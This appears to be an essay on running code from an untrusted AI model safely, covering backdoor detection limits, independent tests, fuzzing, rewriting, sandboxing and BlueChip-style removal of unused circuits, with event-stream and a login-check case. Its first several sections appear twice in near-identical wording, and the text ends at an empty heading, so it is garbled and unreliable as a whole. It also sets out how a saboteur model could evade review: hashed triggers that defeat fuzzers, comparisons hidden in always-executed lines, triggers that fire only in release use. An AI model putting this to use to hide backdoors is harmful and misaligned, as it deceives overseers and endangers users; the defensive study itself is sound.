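# Running code from an untrusted AI without having to find its backdoors: rewriting, testing, sandboxing and permissions

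## What the defences are and what they defend against

People who ask an AI model for code usually check it before they run it. A colleague or a second model reviews the change, and the code has to pass a set of tests. These checks often miss honest mistakes, and harmful behaviour that a model planted on purpose would be harder to catch. The model would put it where reviewers are unlikely to look, and sometimes it would go undetected.

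Several engineering methods give some protection even if nobody notices the harmful part of the code. A team can run tests that the code's author never saw, delete the parts that no test uses, or require a mathematical proof that the code does its job. It can have another model rewrite the code, or compare several versions from different authors. It can also run the code inside an enforced boundary, with so few permissions that a hidden part can do little harm. Engineers developed most of these methods before AI could write code, to protect against ordinary bugs and human attackers who slip malicious code into shared software.

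In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert malicious behaviour into the programs it compiled, and that even a careful reading of the source would not reveal it. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) applies this idea to models that write code. An attacker tampers with a public model so that it writes exploitable code only when it meets some cue, such as a particular copyright header. An analyst can examine a compiler instruction by instruction, but McDanel considers direct inspection of a model's parameters infeasible for now. The defences apply equally whether a model came to behave this way through tampering or through its ordinary training.

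### Backdoors and their authors

A backdoor is behaviour that an author hides in code so that it acts only under conditions the author chose. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates it, and the payload is what it then does. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state in which the attacker ends up. One of their real examples is a D-Link router whose settings page let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string. The input came over the network, the trigger was a comparison with that string, the payload was a jump past the password check, and the privileged state was a logged-in session. They argue that a backdoor lacking any of these parts doesn't work.

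It can be hard to show that a backdoor was planted deliberately, because some take the form of a bug, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker seize control of the program. Thomas and Francillon concede that nobody can tell a planted bug from an accidental one on technical evidence alone. This makes it hard to assign blame, but it matters less for defences that work without detection, since a rewrite or tight permissions can limit the damage whatever the author intended.

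A saboteur is an author, here usually an AI model, that deliberately writes backdoors and tries to keep them unnoticed. An untrusted model is a capable model that the team can't rule out as a saboteur, though most such models may be harmless. A trusted model is one the team judges not to be a saboteur, and it is usually weaker. If it were just as good at programming, the team could avoid the problem by giving it all the work.

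### What detection leaves behind

Suppose a team takes in 1,000 code changes, 10 of which contain a backdoor. A reviewer, human or machine, catches 80% of the backdoored changes and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. The reviewer therefore finds 8 backdoors, misses 2, and flags about 20 of the 990 clean changes. The team has to investigate about 28 alarms, and roughly seven in ten are false.

The review still helps, because it cuts the share of passed changes that contain a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%. But one backdoor in the wrong place can be enough to cause serious harm. If the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each backdoor, it catches all ten only about 11% of the time. Even with a 95% catch rate, at least one gets through about 40% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9% of backdoors without raising more false alarms than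 the team can handle.

Measured results for detection tools vary widely. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, built a benchmark of 17 backdoors, 7 authentic and 10 of their own making. Their tool, ROSA, found all 17, in an hour and a half on average. An older tool, Stringer, found 4 and raised 44 times as many false alarms. ROSA uses fuzzing, which runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. It then looks for inputs of the same kind, such as two wrong passwords, that lead the program to make different requests to the operating system. A person then has to review about 7 suspicious behaviours per program.

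That is a strong result, but I think it only slightly weakens the case for anything beyond detection.

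## What the defences are and what they defend against

People usually check AI-written code before they run it. A colleague or a second model reviews the change, and the code has to pass a set of tests. These checks often miss honest mistakes. Deliberate harm is harder to catch, because a model that planted harmful behaviour in its code would put it where reviewers are unlikely to look, and they would sometimes miss it.

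Several engineering methods still give some protection when that happens, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the harmful part. A team can run tests that the code's author never saw, delete the parts that no test uses, or require a mathematical proof that the code does its job. It can have another model rewrite the code, or compare several versions from different authors. It can also run the code inside an enforced boundary with few permissions, which limits what a hidden part can do. Most of these methods are older than code-writing AI. Engineers built them to protect against ordinary bugs and human attackers who slip malicious code into shared software.

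In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert malicious behaviour into the programs it compiled, so that even a perfectly careful reader of the source would find nothing. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) replaces the compiler with a model that writes code. An attacker tampers with a public model so that it writes exploitable code only when it meets some cue, such as a particular copyright header. An analyst can inspect a compiler instruction by instruction, but McDanel considers it infeasible for now to inspect a model's parameters directly. The defences work the same way whether the model's behaviour came from tampering or from ordinary training.

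### Backdoors and their authors

A backdoor is behaviour that an author deliberately hides in code and that occurs only under conditions the author chose. The input or circumstance that activates it is the trigger, and what it then does is the payload. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger, a payload, and the privileged state in which the attacker ends up. One of their real examples is a D-Link router whose settings page let in anyone whose browser identified itself with a particular string. The input came over the network, the trigger was a comparison with that string, the payload was a jump past the password check, and the privileged state was a logged-in session. Thomas and Francillon argue that a backdoor needs all four parts to work.

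Some backdoors are deliberately planted bugs, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker seize control of the program. Thomas and Francillon concede that nobody can tell from technical evidence alone whether a bug of this kind was planted or accidental. This makes it hard to assign blame, but it matters less for defences that work without detection, since a rewrite or a tight set of permissions can limit the damage whether or not the bug was deliberate.

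A saboteur is an author, here usually an AI model, that deliberately writes backdoors and tries to hide them. An untrusted model is a capable model that may well be harmless, but the team can't rule out that it is a saboteur. A trusted model is one that the team judges not to be a saboteur, and it is usually weaker. If it were just as good at programming, the team could avoid the problem by giving it all the work.

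### What detection leaves behind

Suppose a team receives 1,000 code changes, 10 of which contain a backdoor. A reviewer, human or machine, catches 80% of the backdoored changes and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. The reviewer finds 8 backdoors, misses 2, and flags about 20 of the 990 clean changes. The team then has about 28 flagged changes to investigate, and about 70% of them are false alarms.

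The review still helps, since about 0.2% of the changes that pass contain a backdoor, down from 1% before review. But one backdoor in the wrong place can be enough to cause serious harm. If the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each backdoor, it catches all ten only about 11% of the time. With a catch rate of 95%, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 40%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9% of backdoors without raising more false alarms than the team can handle.

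Detection tools have performed very differently in tests. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 17 backdoors, 7 authentic and 10 synthetic. An older tool, Stringer, found 4 of them, while their own tool, ROSA, found all 17, in an hour and a half on average. Stringer also raised 44 times as many false alarms as ROSA. ROSA uses fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs. It then looks for inputs of the same kind, such as two wrong passwords, that make the program send different requests to the operating system. A person then has to review about 7 suspicious behaviours on average.

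ROSA's result is strong, but the test was easier than defending against an untrusted AI, because no adversary had the chance to study ROSA first and write backdoors to evade it. A fuzzer also has to reach the trigger through the program's inputs, and some triggers depend on where the code runs and which larger program contains it.

The 80% in the example has the same weakness. It comes from tests on a particular collection of backdoors, and a saboteur has no reason to submit a fair sample of that collection. Suppose the saboteur drafts five versions of each backdoor, and each version independently has a 20% chance of slipping past the reviewer. The chance that at least one of the five would slip past is about 67%. If the saboteur can tell which one, the catch rate in use drops from 80% to 33%, and the team misses between 6 and 7 of the 10 backdoors on average, while its records still list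 a catch rate of 80%. A real saboteur would judge its drafts less accurately, so 33% is pessimistic for five drafts, but it could also write more than five.

Some evidence suggests that reworking malicious code helps it get past a model. In *Lexo*, Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025) reworked two malicious software components to look innocuous, then asked GPT-5 mini to write equivalent versions without anything malicious. The model left the malicious parts in. Two components are a very small sample, and later models may do better, but the saboteurs of interest will also be later models and may be better at hiding malicious code.

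### Four conditions for harm

For a backdoor to do harm, four things have to happen. An author writes it. It survives into the release, the version that people actually run. Somebody or something reaches the trigger. And the surroundings permit the payload to do what it does. The probability of harm from a given piece of code is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

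P(harm) = P(written) × P(survives) × P(trigger reached) × P(payload permitted)

Detection affects the second factor by stopping the backdoors it recognises. The other defences affect the second or fourth factor, and can do so without recognising any backdoors.

| Defence | What the team does | Condition it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Checks the code with tests that its author could not see or shape | Survival into the release |
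| Removal of unused code | Deletes whatever no test exercises | Survival into the release |
| Proof | Accepts only code with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do | Survival into the release |
| Rewriting | Has a trusted model rewrite the code (trusted editing), or write a component anew from its observed behaviour (regeneration) | Survival into the release |
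| Comparison of versions | Obtains several versions of the same code and looks for disagreements | Survival into the release |
| Sandbox | Runs the code inside an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and machines it can reach | Payload permitted |
| Least privilege | Gives each program, component or agent only the permissions its task needs | Payload permitted |

Whoever trains and selects the model controls the first factor. The saboteur mostly controls the third, because it picks the trigger and can choose one that it expects to come up only in real use.

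Because the factors multiply, two mediocre defences can together make a decent one. In the running example, 2 backdoors survive review. If a sandbox then blocks nine payloads in ten, the expected number that can do harm drops to 0.2. This assumes that backdoors which are hard to spot are no harder to block than the rest, which is doubtful if the saboteur knows about both defences.

### Case A: the event-stream attack

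Event-stream was a popular JavaScript package for handling streams of data, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (Grander and Tal, 2018) counts 3,931 other packages that depended on it. Its original author had largely stopped working on it. In the late summer of 2018 a stranger offered to help, got full publishing rights, and made a few harmless improvements.

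On 9 September the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which added a small package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. Flatmap-stream was clean at the time, but event-stream accepted compatible updates to it automatically instead of requiring one fixed version. On 5 October an update to flatmap-stream added malicious code, and new installations of event-stream began to fetch it. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the extra code appeared only in the package on the npm registry, so anyone who read the public source repository would have seen two harmless files.

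Most of the malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the one-line description of whatever project had included the package. Only Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, had the right description. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes what the code did once decrypted. It first checked whether Copay's developers were building a version for release, and did nothing in their internal test builds. In a release build, it copied itself into another library inside the wallet, which carried it to users' phones and computers. There it checked whether the wallet was on the live Bitcoin network and held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. If so, it replaced the function that returns the wallet's private keys with one that also sent them to a server in Malaysia.

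According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the code stole account data only from wallets with balances above the threshold. But Arvanitis and colleagues, who read the code line by line, found that it sent account data whatever the balance and applied the threshold only to the private keys. In both accounts, the attack worked only through Copay, which confirmed to npm that its versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 shipped with the malicious code.

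No security review found the malicious code. It called an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning in an unrelated development tool, and a programmer reported the warning as a nuisance on 29 October. Another user suspected an attack on 20 November, and npm removed the package on the 26th, 52 days after the malicious update. By then, Grander and Tal write, there had been some 8 million downloads. Investigators had the code but learned its target only when one of them tried the descriptions of many npm packages as keys until one worked. Arvanitis and colleagues judge that tools that scan code without running it would probably have missed the attack because of the encryption, and that tools that watch code as it runs would very probably have missed it because of the trigger.

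Throughout, programs that used event-stream got correct results, and so did the wallet when it requested its own keys. Case A has a side-effect payload, meaning one that acts outside the code's stated job. Here it altered a file and sent data over the network.

### Case B: a login check with one secret value

Case B is invented and much simpler. An untrusted model writes a function that takes a user name and a 64-bit access code and returns whether to let the user in. The function behaves correctly for every access code except one secret value, for which it returns yes whatever the user name.

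This is an in-function payload, one that corrupts the code's own result. The entire payload is a wrong "yes", and the function opens no extra file and contacts no server. Thomas and Francillon treat this as a special case in their scheme, where the payload is a single step from the trigger to the logged-in state.

A 64-bit code has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. A tester who submits a billion random codes has roughly one chance in 18 billion of hitting the secret one, and at a million codes a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years. A tester who can observe the program's internals as it runs has better methods. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate ROSA with a very similar backdoor, a fixed password in the Unix command sudo, and modern fuzzers can often work out such a constant from the comparison in the code. Case B assumes a saboteur competent enough to prevent this.

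Many real products have contained similar but cruder backdoors. Thomas and Francillon's list of eleven real backdoors includes several cameras and video recorders with passwords built in by the maker. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) describes how part of this code let an attacker bypass the login for remote administration, using a secret password that worked with any valid user name. A Rapid7 researcher told the news site Threatpost that the password's author had disguised it as leftover debugging code. The security company Fox-IT took six hours to find the password, even though it knew from Juniper's advisory that there was something to find. Rapid7 counted about 26,000 of these firewalls with the relevant service open to the internet.

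### Why the payload decides which defence can work

A side-effect payload needs access that the code's stated job may not require. Flatmap-stream existed to transform data, and Arvanitis and colleagues observe that such a computation has no reason to touch the file system. A tight boundary around it could therefore block the payload's requests without breaking anything, even if whoever set the boundary didn't know about the attack. The boundary's placement matters a great deal, because the wallet as a whole has to hold private keys and talk to servers, and a boundary around all of it would have to allow both.

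Permissions can't block the wrong login in Case B, because the login check must be allowed to accept users. Once it accepts an attacker, the rest of the system treats them like any other user and grants whatever access that user has. Permissions can limit what the account reaches afterwards, but they can't make the login decision correct. To check that decision, the team needs an independent source of the right answer, such as a specification to prove the code against or a second version written by somebody else.

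Rewriting also defends better against harmful side effects than against corrupted results. Lamprou and colleagues built Lexo to regenerate a component from examples of its inputs and outputs. They limit its scope to malicious components that return correct results while doing damage on the side, like flatmap-stream. If a component returns corrupted results while Lexo is collecting examples, the new version will reproduce the corruption. A corrupted result that never appears in the examples may be lost in the rewrite, so the rare trigger in Case B, which hides the sabotage from testing, could make rewriting more likely to remove it.

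A backdoor's trigger can be a misleading guide to which of these two kinds it is. One of the attacks that Lamprou and colleagues tested Lexo on is hidden in a small text-comparison package that a login module uses. It is triggered by one particular string, as in Case B, but its payload is a side effect, as in Case A, because it gains access to the server's files. A boundary that denied the package access to files could block that payload but would do nothing about Case B, even though both backdoors are triggered by a secret value at a login.

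Some of these defences depend on a reviewer's suspicions again if a team applies them only where the reviewer is most suspicious. This is tempting because rewriting every change takes time and money, as does having a person approve every network connection. But the reviewer's mistakes then matter again. If the team in the earlier example rewrites only the 28 flagged changes, the 2 backdoors that the reviewer missed stay in the release. The team is still better off than with detection alone, because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary rewrite and nobody has to establish whether the change was malicious. That makes it practical to rewrite the most suspicious 200 of the 1,000 changes, though a saboteur good enough to keep its backdoors among the other 800 would still get them through.

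## Writing tests that the code's author cannot steer

Once a team has tests, it can run them on every change with little effort, so it doesn't have to guess which changes need testing. But a saboteur that writes the tests for its own code can leave out every input that would expose the backdoor, or write a test that expects the wrong answer. The code then passes its tests despite the backdoor.

To prevent this, a person or a trusted model writes the tests from the requirement (the team's description of what it asked for) without looking at the code. The team doesn't use a second copy of the untrusted model, because that copy may be a saboteur too. The team keeps the finished tests away from the code's author and measures how many deliberately inserted faults they catch before relying on them.

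### Why the requirement is the better source

Faulty code can mislead even an honest tester who reads it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 language models write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, each paired with its later fix. When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests enforced the bug, passing on the buggy version and failing on the fixed one, compared with 0.46% when they were given the fixed code. One of the buggy methods compared two pieces of text and wrongly reported a difference when the same characters were stored in two different types of object. A model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

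The researchers then had each model describe what the method was supposed to do and generate tests from that description with the code removed. The table gives averages across the models.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that found the bug | Tests that enforced the bug | Methods, out of 318, whose bug at least one test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 |
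| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 |

Adding a description helped little when models could still see the code. Models that saw neither the description nor the method's code, only its signature and the surrounding class, found bugs in more methods than models that read the code. More capable models may not solve the problem, since the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also tended to write the most bug-enforcing tests from buggy code.

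Even the best arrangement found the bug in only 23% of the methods. The bugs were accidental, and the models date from 2025. The descriptions also came from the buggy code. A team commissioning new code can avoid that handicap because it has a requirement before any code exists.

Keeping the tests secret matters because an author that knows them can write code that behaves well on exactly those inputs. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, gives a model a description of a problem in an open-source project and the project's code before the fix, but not the tests that grade its answer. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks, so they must have seen that material in training. In one task, the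 hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes and mentioned in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

A team that wants secret tests should write new ones instead of borrowing them from a public project. It should also limit feedback, because an author that can resubmit many times and read each failure report will gradually learn what the tests contain.

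### Random tests and the size of the trigger

The simplest kind is the example test, which fixes one input and the expected answer. For the login check in Case B, a tester creates an account for a user called Ada and checks that her own access code gets a yes. Two more tests check that a wrong code and a user who doesn't exist each get a no.

In a property-based test, the tester writes a rule that the code must satisfy, and a tool generates the inputs. Here the rule could be that no access code except the one on record may let a user in. The tool can then try millions of random codes without anyone writing down the expected results, because the rule determines them.

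The chance that this finds the secret value is easy to work out. Suppose that the trigger is one particular value of k bits. There are 2ᵏ possible values, so a random test hits the trigger with probability 2⁻ᵏ and misses it with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ, which gives

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ

A 20-bit trigger has about 1.05 million possible values, so a million random tests have about a 61% chance of hitting it. For a billion tests against the 64-bit trigger in Case B, the formula gives the chance of about one in 18 billion mentioned earlier. When k is large, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−n/2ᵏ), so a 95% chance of a hit takes about 3 × 2ᵏ tests.

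| Trigger size | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 3.1 million | 3 seconds |
| 32 bits | 13 billion | 3.6 hours |
| 40 bits | 3.3 trillion | 38 days |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 million years |

Each extra bit in a backdoor's trigger doubles the tester's work and adds almost nothing to the saboteur's. But ordinary users will never enter a long trigger by accident either. A long trigger therefore works if somebody who knows the value intends to use it, but not if the payload is meant to go off by itself during normal use.

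### When fuzzing beats random guessing

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and makes small changes to those to produce the next batch. For a long time, this method couldn't get past comparisons with long constants. If the constant is eight bytes long, a guess with seven bytes right sends the program down the same path as a guess with none right, so coverage doesn't show which guess is closer.

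Kokkonis and colleagues explain that newer fuzzers can split such a comparison into single bytes. Each correct byte then opens a new path, so the fuzzer can keep that byte and move on to the next. For a 64-bit code, this takes at most 256 tries for each of the 8 bytes, or 2,048 in all, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the whole value at once. In all ten runs, their fuzzer found the nine-character password they had planted in sudo, after about eight minutes on average. The password was 72 bits long, which is longer than the secret value in Case B.

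A hashed comparison removes this advantage. A hash function turns an input into a scrambled value of fixed length, and there is no practical way to reverse a good one. If the code hashes what the user enters and compares the result with a stored hash, an entry with seven correct bytes produces a hash that looks no closer to the stored one than the hash of any other wrong entry. The fuzzer may be able to read the stored hash in the program, but it can't compute the input that produces it, so its odds fall back to those in the formula. For a related reason, Kokkonis and colleagues left the real backdoor in the compression tool xz out of their benchmark. Its trigger requires a valid cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce. A hash in Case B also need not look odd to a reviewer, because login code often hashes secrets for good reasons.

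The fuzzer also has to recognise a backdoor when it reaches one. Most fuzzers look for crashes, and a competently written backdoor doesn't cause one. The rule from the property-based test lets the fuzzer detect such a backdoor, because any wrong code that is accepted counts as a failure. Fuzzing is compatible with the advice to write tests without looking at the source code, as long as the fuzzer uses the source code only to choose inputs and the expected answers come from the requirement.

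In the experiments by Kokkonis and colleagues, recognizing a backdoor was easier than triggering it. Their tool missed the backdoor in 24 of 180 runs, and in all 24 the fuzzer had never generated an input that triggered it. Ten of these misses involved a single router backdoor, which the fuzzer never reached from its standard starting inputs. When the researchers started it from inputs aimed at web addresses, where the trigger was, it reached the backdoor in seven of ten runs. Guessing roughly where a trigger might be can evidently help a lot, though a saboteur will try to put it where testers won't guess.

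### Measuring the strength of a set of tests

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. If nobody has tested the login check with an unknown user, the coverage report will show that the lines handling unknown users never ran, and the team can add a test. If the saboteur in Case B had given the secret value its own branch, the report would also expose that branch, and the team could delete it as unused. But a saboteur can put the comparison with the secret value into a line that every login executes, and then the backdoor doesn't stop line coverage from reaching 100%. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. A test that calls the login check and ignores the answer adds as much coverage as one that verifies it.

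Mutation testing addresses this second weakness. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines it as making small changes to a program and rerunning the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. A mutant is killed if it changes the test outcome. Otherwise it survives, which exposes a gap in the tests. The mutation score is the proportion of mutants killed. For example, a mutant of the login check might compare only the first half of the access code. It would survive tests that try only Ada's access code and random wrong ones, but a test using the correct first half and a wrong second half would kill it.

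Case B is in effect a mutant of a correct login check that survives every practical set of tests. Mutation tools don't normally produce mutants like it, because they usually make changes such as swapping a plus for a minus or one comparison for another. A set of tests could kill all of those mutants and still let the secret value through. More sophisticated mutants do improve the tests. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes tests while another writes mutants to get past them, and cites an earlier finding that mutants from GPT-4 raised the detection of real faults by nearly 30% over the best rule-based tool. Such a system still can't deal with Case B, because every possible secret value makes a different mutant that needs its own test.

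Both measures have a further problem when the code is under suspicion. A second study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), compared these scores with the detection of real bugs for 101,123 model-written tests. The scores were informative, at least for comparing models, when the models had seen code without the bug. Coverage was unreliable when the code contained the bug, and mutation testing didn't apply at all, because it requires tests that pass on the original code and so excludes the ones that expose the bug. A team can avoid this problem by measuring its tests on code it trusts, such as a slow and simple login check from a trusted model, before running them on the untrusted version.

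### How good model-written tests are

A trusted model will often write the tests, because few teams can spare people for it. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. The analysis covered the roughly 72% of tests that ran properly. Where a function could receive a missing value, the tests included one in only 34.8% of cases. They included an empty value in 38.8% of cases and a negative number in 23.8%. For true-or-false inputs, they covered more than 93% on average. The models concentrated on normal use, as human testers tend to.

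The tests were worst at checking error handling. When the researchers emptied a block of code that handles an error, the tests caught the change about one time in ten. This is a serious gap for a login check, because a classic mistake is to let the user in when the account lookup fails, and tests that never make the lookup fail won't find it. A team can correct much of this by explicitly asking for tests of missing, empty and failing cases. Shi and colleagues gave the models the source code to read, so their study doesn't measure how well models write tests from a requirement alone.

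Many wrong programs also pass tests written by human developers. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined code changes from three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that belong to the original fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing changes failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each change from the human fix, and 29.6% of the changes behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these changes by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of the passing changes were incorrect.

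*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found a higher rate after strengthening the tests for the same 500 tasks. It first added tests for lines that the old ones had missed, then created plausible but wrong solutions and added tests to reject them. Of 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed. Models wrote the additional tests, and some of the rejections may be mistakes. Still, the systems under test were presumably trying to write correct code, and somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the changes that passed were wrong. A saboteur looking for gaps in the tests should be able to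 get wrong code past them more often.

Tests can also fail correct programs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details, for example by importing a function whose name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 struggled with, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the flaw that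 OpenAI's engineers cited most often was that the tests were too weak, while a pipeline of AI agents found this flaw in 4.1%.

False failures can also weaken security. A team whose tests often fail on good code will start to override them, and may then override a real failure too.

### Triggers that no test input can reach

The formula holds only if the trigger is among the inputs that the tester generates. In Case A it wasn't, because the malicious code acted only in release builds of the Copay wallet. Testing event-stream by itself could not have set off the payload, however many inputs the tester tried. Many other projects used the package and passed their own tests, but those results were no evidence that it was safe for Copay.

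A tester can try to imitate real conditions by testing the release build, setting the clock forward or using a machine that resembles a customer's. This catches payloads that depend on circumstances the tester thought of. To trigger the theft of private keys from Copay, a tester would have needed a live wallet holding enough Bitcoin to pass the attack's threshold, and few test laboratories keep one. The tester would also have had to record the wallet's network connections to notice the theft, because the wallet still returned the right keys.

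A long run of passing tests does establish a limit on how often the code goes wrong in ordinary use. If a login check gave the wrong answer on a share p of random logins, it would pass n random tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After a million passes, the team can be 95% confident that the check fails on fewer than about 3 in a million logins of the kind it tested. A saboteur has to make its payload trigger less often than that, or make it depend on something outside the tests.

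This record of ordinary behaviour also makes it safe to change code that nobody fully trusts. When the team deletes part of the login check or replaces it with a rewritten version, it can rerun the same tests to see whether Ada can still log in. The tests must check only the required behaviour. If a test depended on the original author's function names, a good replacement would fail it, and the team might keep the untrusted version because it was the only one that passed.

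## Removing code that no test uses

A backdoor has to stay inactive during testing, so no result that the tests check can depend on it. A team can therefore get rid of the backdoor by removing or disabling all the code that makes no difference to any test, without having to identify which parts are malicious. Legitimate code that the tests missed is lost too, and coping with that loss is most of the difficulty.

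### BlueChip

The most complete version of this idea comes from chip design. In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) describe BlueChip, a defence against a rogue engineer who hides a malicious circuit in a processor design. They assume that the engineer can't tamper with the final tests, which a separate group usually runs, and that the system software is trustworthy.

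Engineers test a processor design in simulation before the chip goes into production. During these tests, BlueChip compares pairs of signals where data flows from the first to the second through some logic. If the two signals ever differ, the logic between them has had an effect, and BlueChip removes the pair from its list of suspects. If they stay equal through every test, a plain wire could have replaced the logic without changing any test result. Hicks and colleagues call this method unused circuit identification.

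It is stricter than code coverage. Suppose a circuit outputs a signal called Good unless two control bits are both 1, when it outputs a signal called Attack. Tests with the control bits at 00, 01 and 10 can run every line of the design, which gives 100% coverage. But the output equals Good in all three tests, so the pair of Good and the output stays on the list.

BlueChip then connects the first signal of each remaining pair directly to the second and adds a small circuit that raises an exception, an interruption that hands control to software, whenever the original logic would have produced a different value. The software, an emulator, works out what the current instruction should have done according to the processor's published instruction set, stores the result and lets the program continue. The emulator is 1,759 lines of code and took about a week to write.

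The emulator runs on the same processor, so it also has to avoid the removed circuits. An early version handled a blocked store instruction by issuing the same store again, which raised the same exception endlessly. The researchers fixed this by making the emulator compute each result in a different way, for example by building an "or" out of other logical operations.

The researchers tested BlueChip against three attacks of their own on a SPARC processor design called Leon3, running Linux. The first gave an ordinary program the processor's highest privileges after a particular sequence of instructions. The second let a program read and write memory it wasn't allowed to access. The third was meant to start hidden code inside the processor when a particular value appeared, but the researchers built only its trigger. BlueChip stopped all three. The system carried on normally after two, but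 after the memory attack it kept raising the same exception and made no further progress.

Better tests reduced the number of false positives. In the design with the first attack, the list started with 3,046 pairs. The tests supplied with Leon3 cut it to 103, the official SPARC tests cut it to 87, and five more tests from the researchers cut it to 39. One of those pairs belonged to the attack and the other 38 were innocent. Each of the other two designs also ended with 38 innocent pairs.

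These mistakes had little effect on the test programs, which all ran correctly. Hicks and colleagues report that an exception occurred about every 200 milliseconds in the busiest program. The emulator slowed programs by 0.3% on average, and the extra hardware slowed them by about 1.4%. In one of the three designs, the processor's maximum speed also fell by 5%.

The attacks weren't designed to get past this defence. A 2011 study by some of the BlueChip researchers showed that an attacker can build malicious circuits that unused circuit identification misses.

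### Disrupting triggers in hardware

A related approach leaves any malicious circuit in place but tries to keep the trigger from reaching it. It covers triggers based on elapsed time, a single secret value, or a secret sequence of inputs.

Regular resets can stop a timer from setting off a backdoor. A 40-bit counter in a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second takes about 18 minutes to run out. A simulated test might cover ten million cycles, which is a hundredth of a second of running time, so the counter would not finish during the test. If the chip cuts the power to each unit before the unit has run for longer than it did in the tests, the counter restarts from zero each time. Before cutting the power, the chip has to save, outside the unit, any data that the computation needs.

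Scrambling the inputs protects against a backdoor triggered by a single secret value. A memory unit only has to store data and give it back, so the chip can combine each value with a random number on the way in and undo this on the way out. Scrambling is harder for a unit that calculates, because the chip must recover the right answer from a calculation on scrambled inputs. To square x, the chip can multiply x by a random number y, let the unit compute x²y², and divide the result by y². The unit never receives x, so an attacker who sends the secret value has almost no chance of triggering the backdoor.

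The chip can change the order of requests or mix in dummy ones to keep a secret sequence from triggering a backdoor. If a backdoor in a memory controller is triggered by 50 reads and writes in a set order, the controller will then almost certainly never receive them in that order.

A prototype microcontroller with all these protections needed less than 8% more chip area. Its designers found no suitable scrambling for the unit that adds numbers, so they duplicated that unit. The approach also doesn't cover triggers that depend on physical conditions such as temperature, and a reset doesn't erase a count in permanent memory. Similarly, restarting a software service every night defeats a backdoor that counts hours in memory, but not one that reads the date or keeps its count in a file.

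### Cutting unused code out of software

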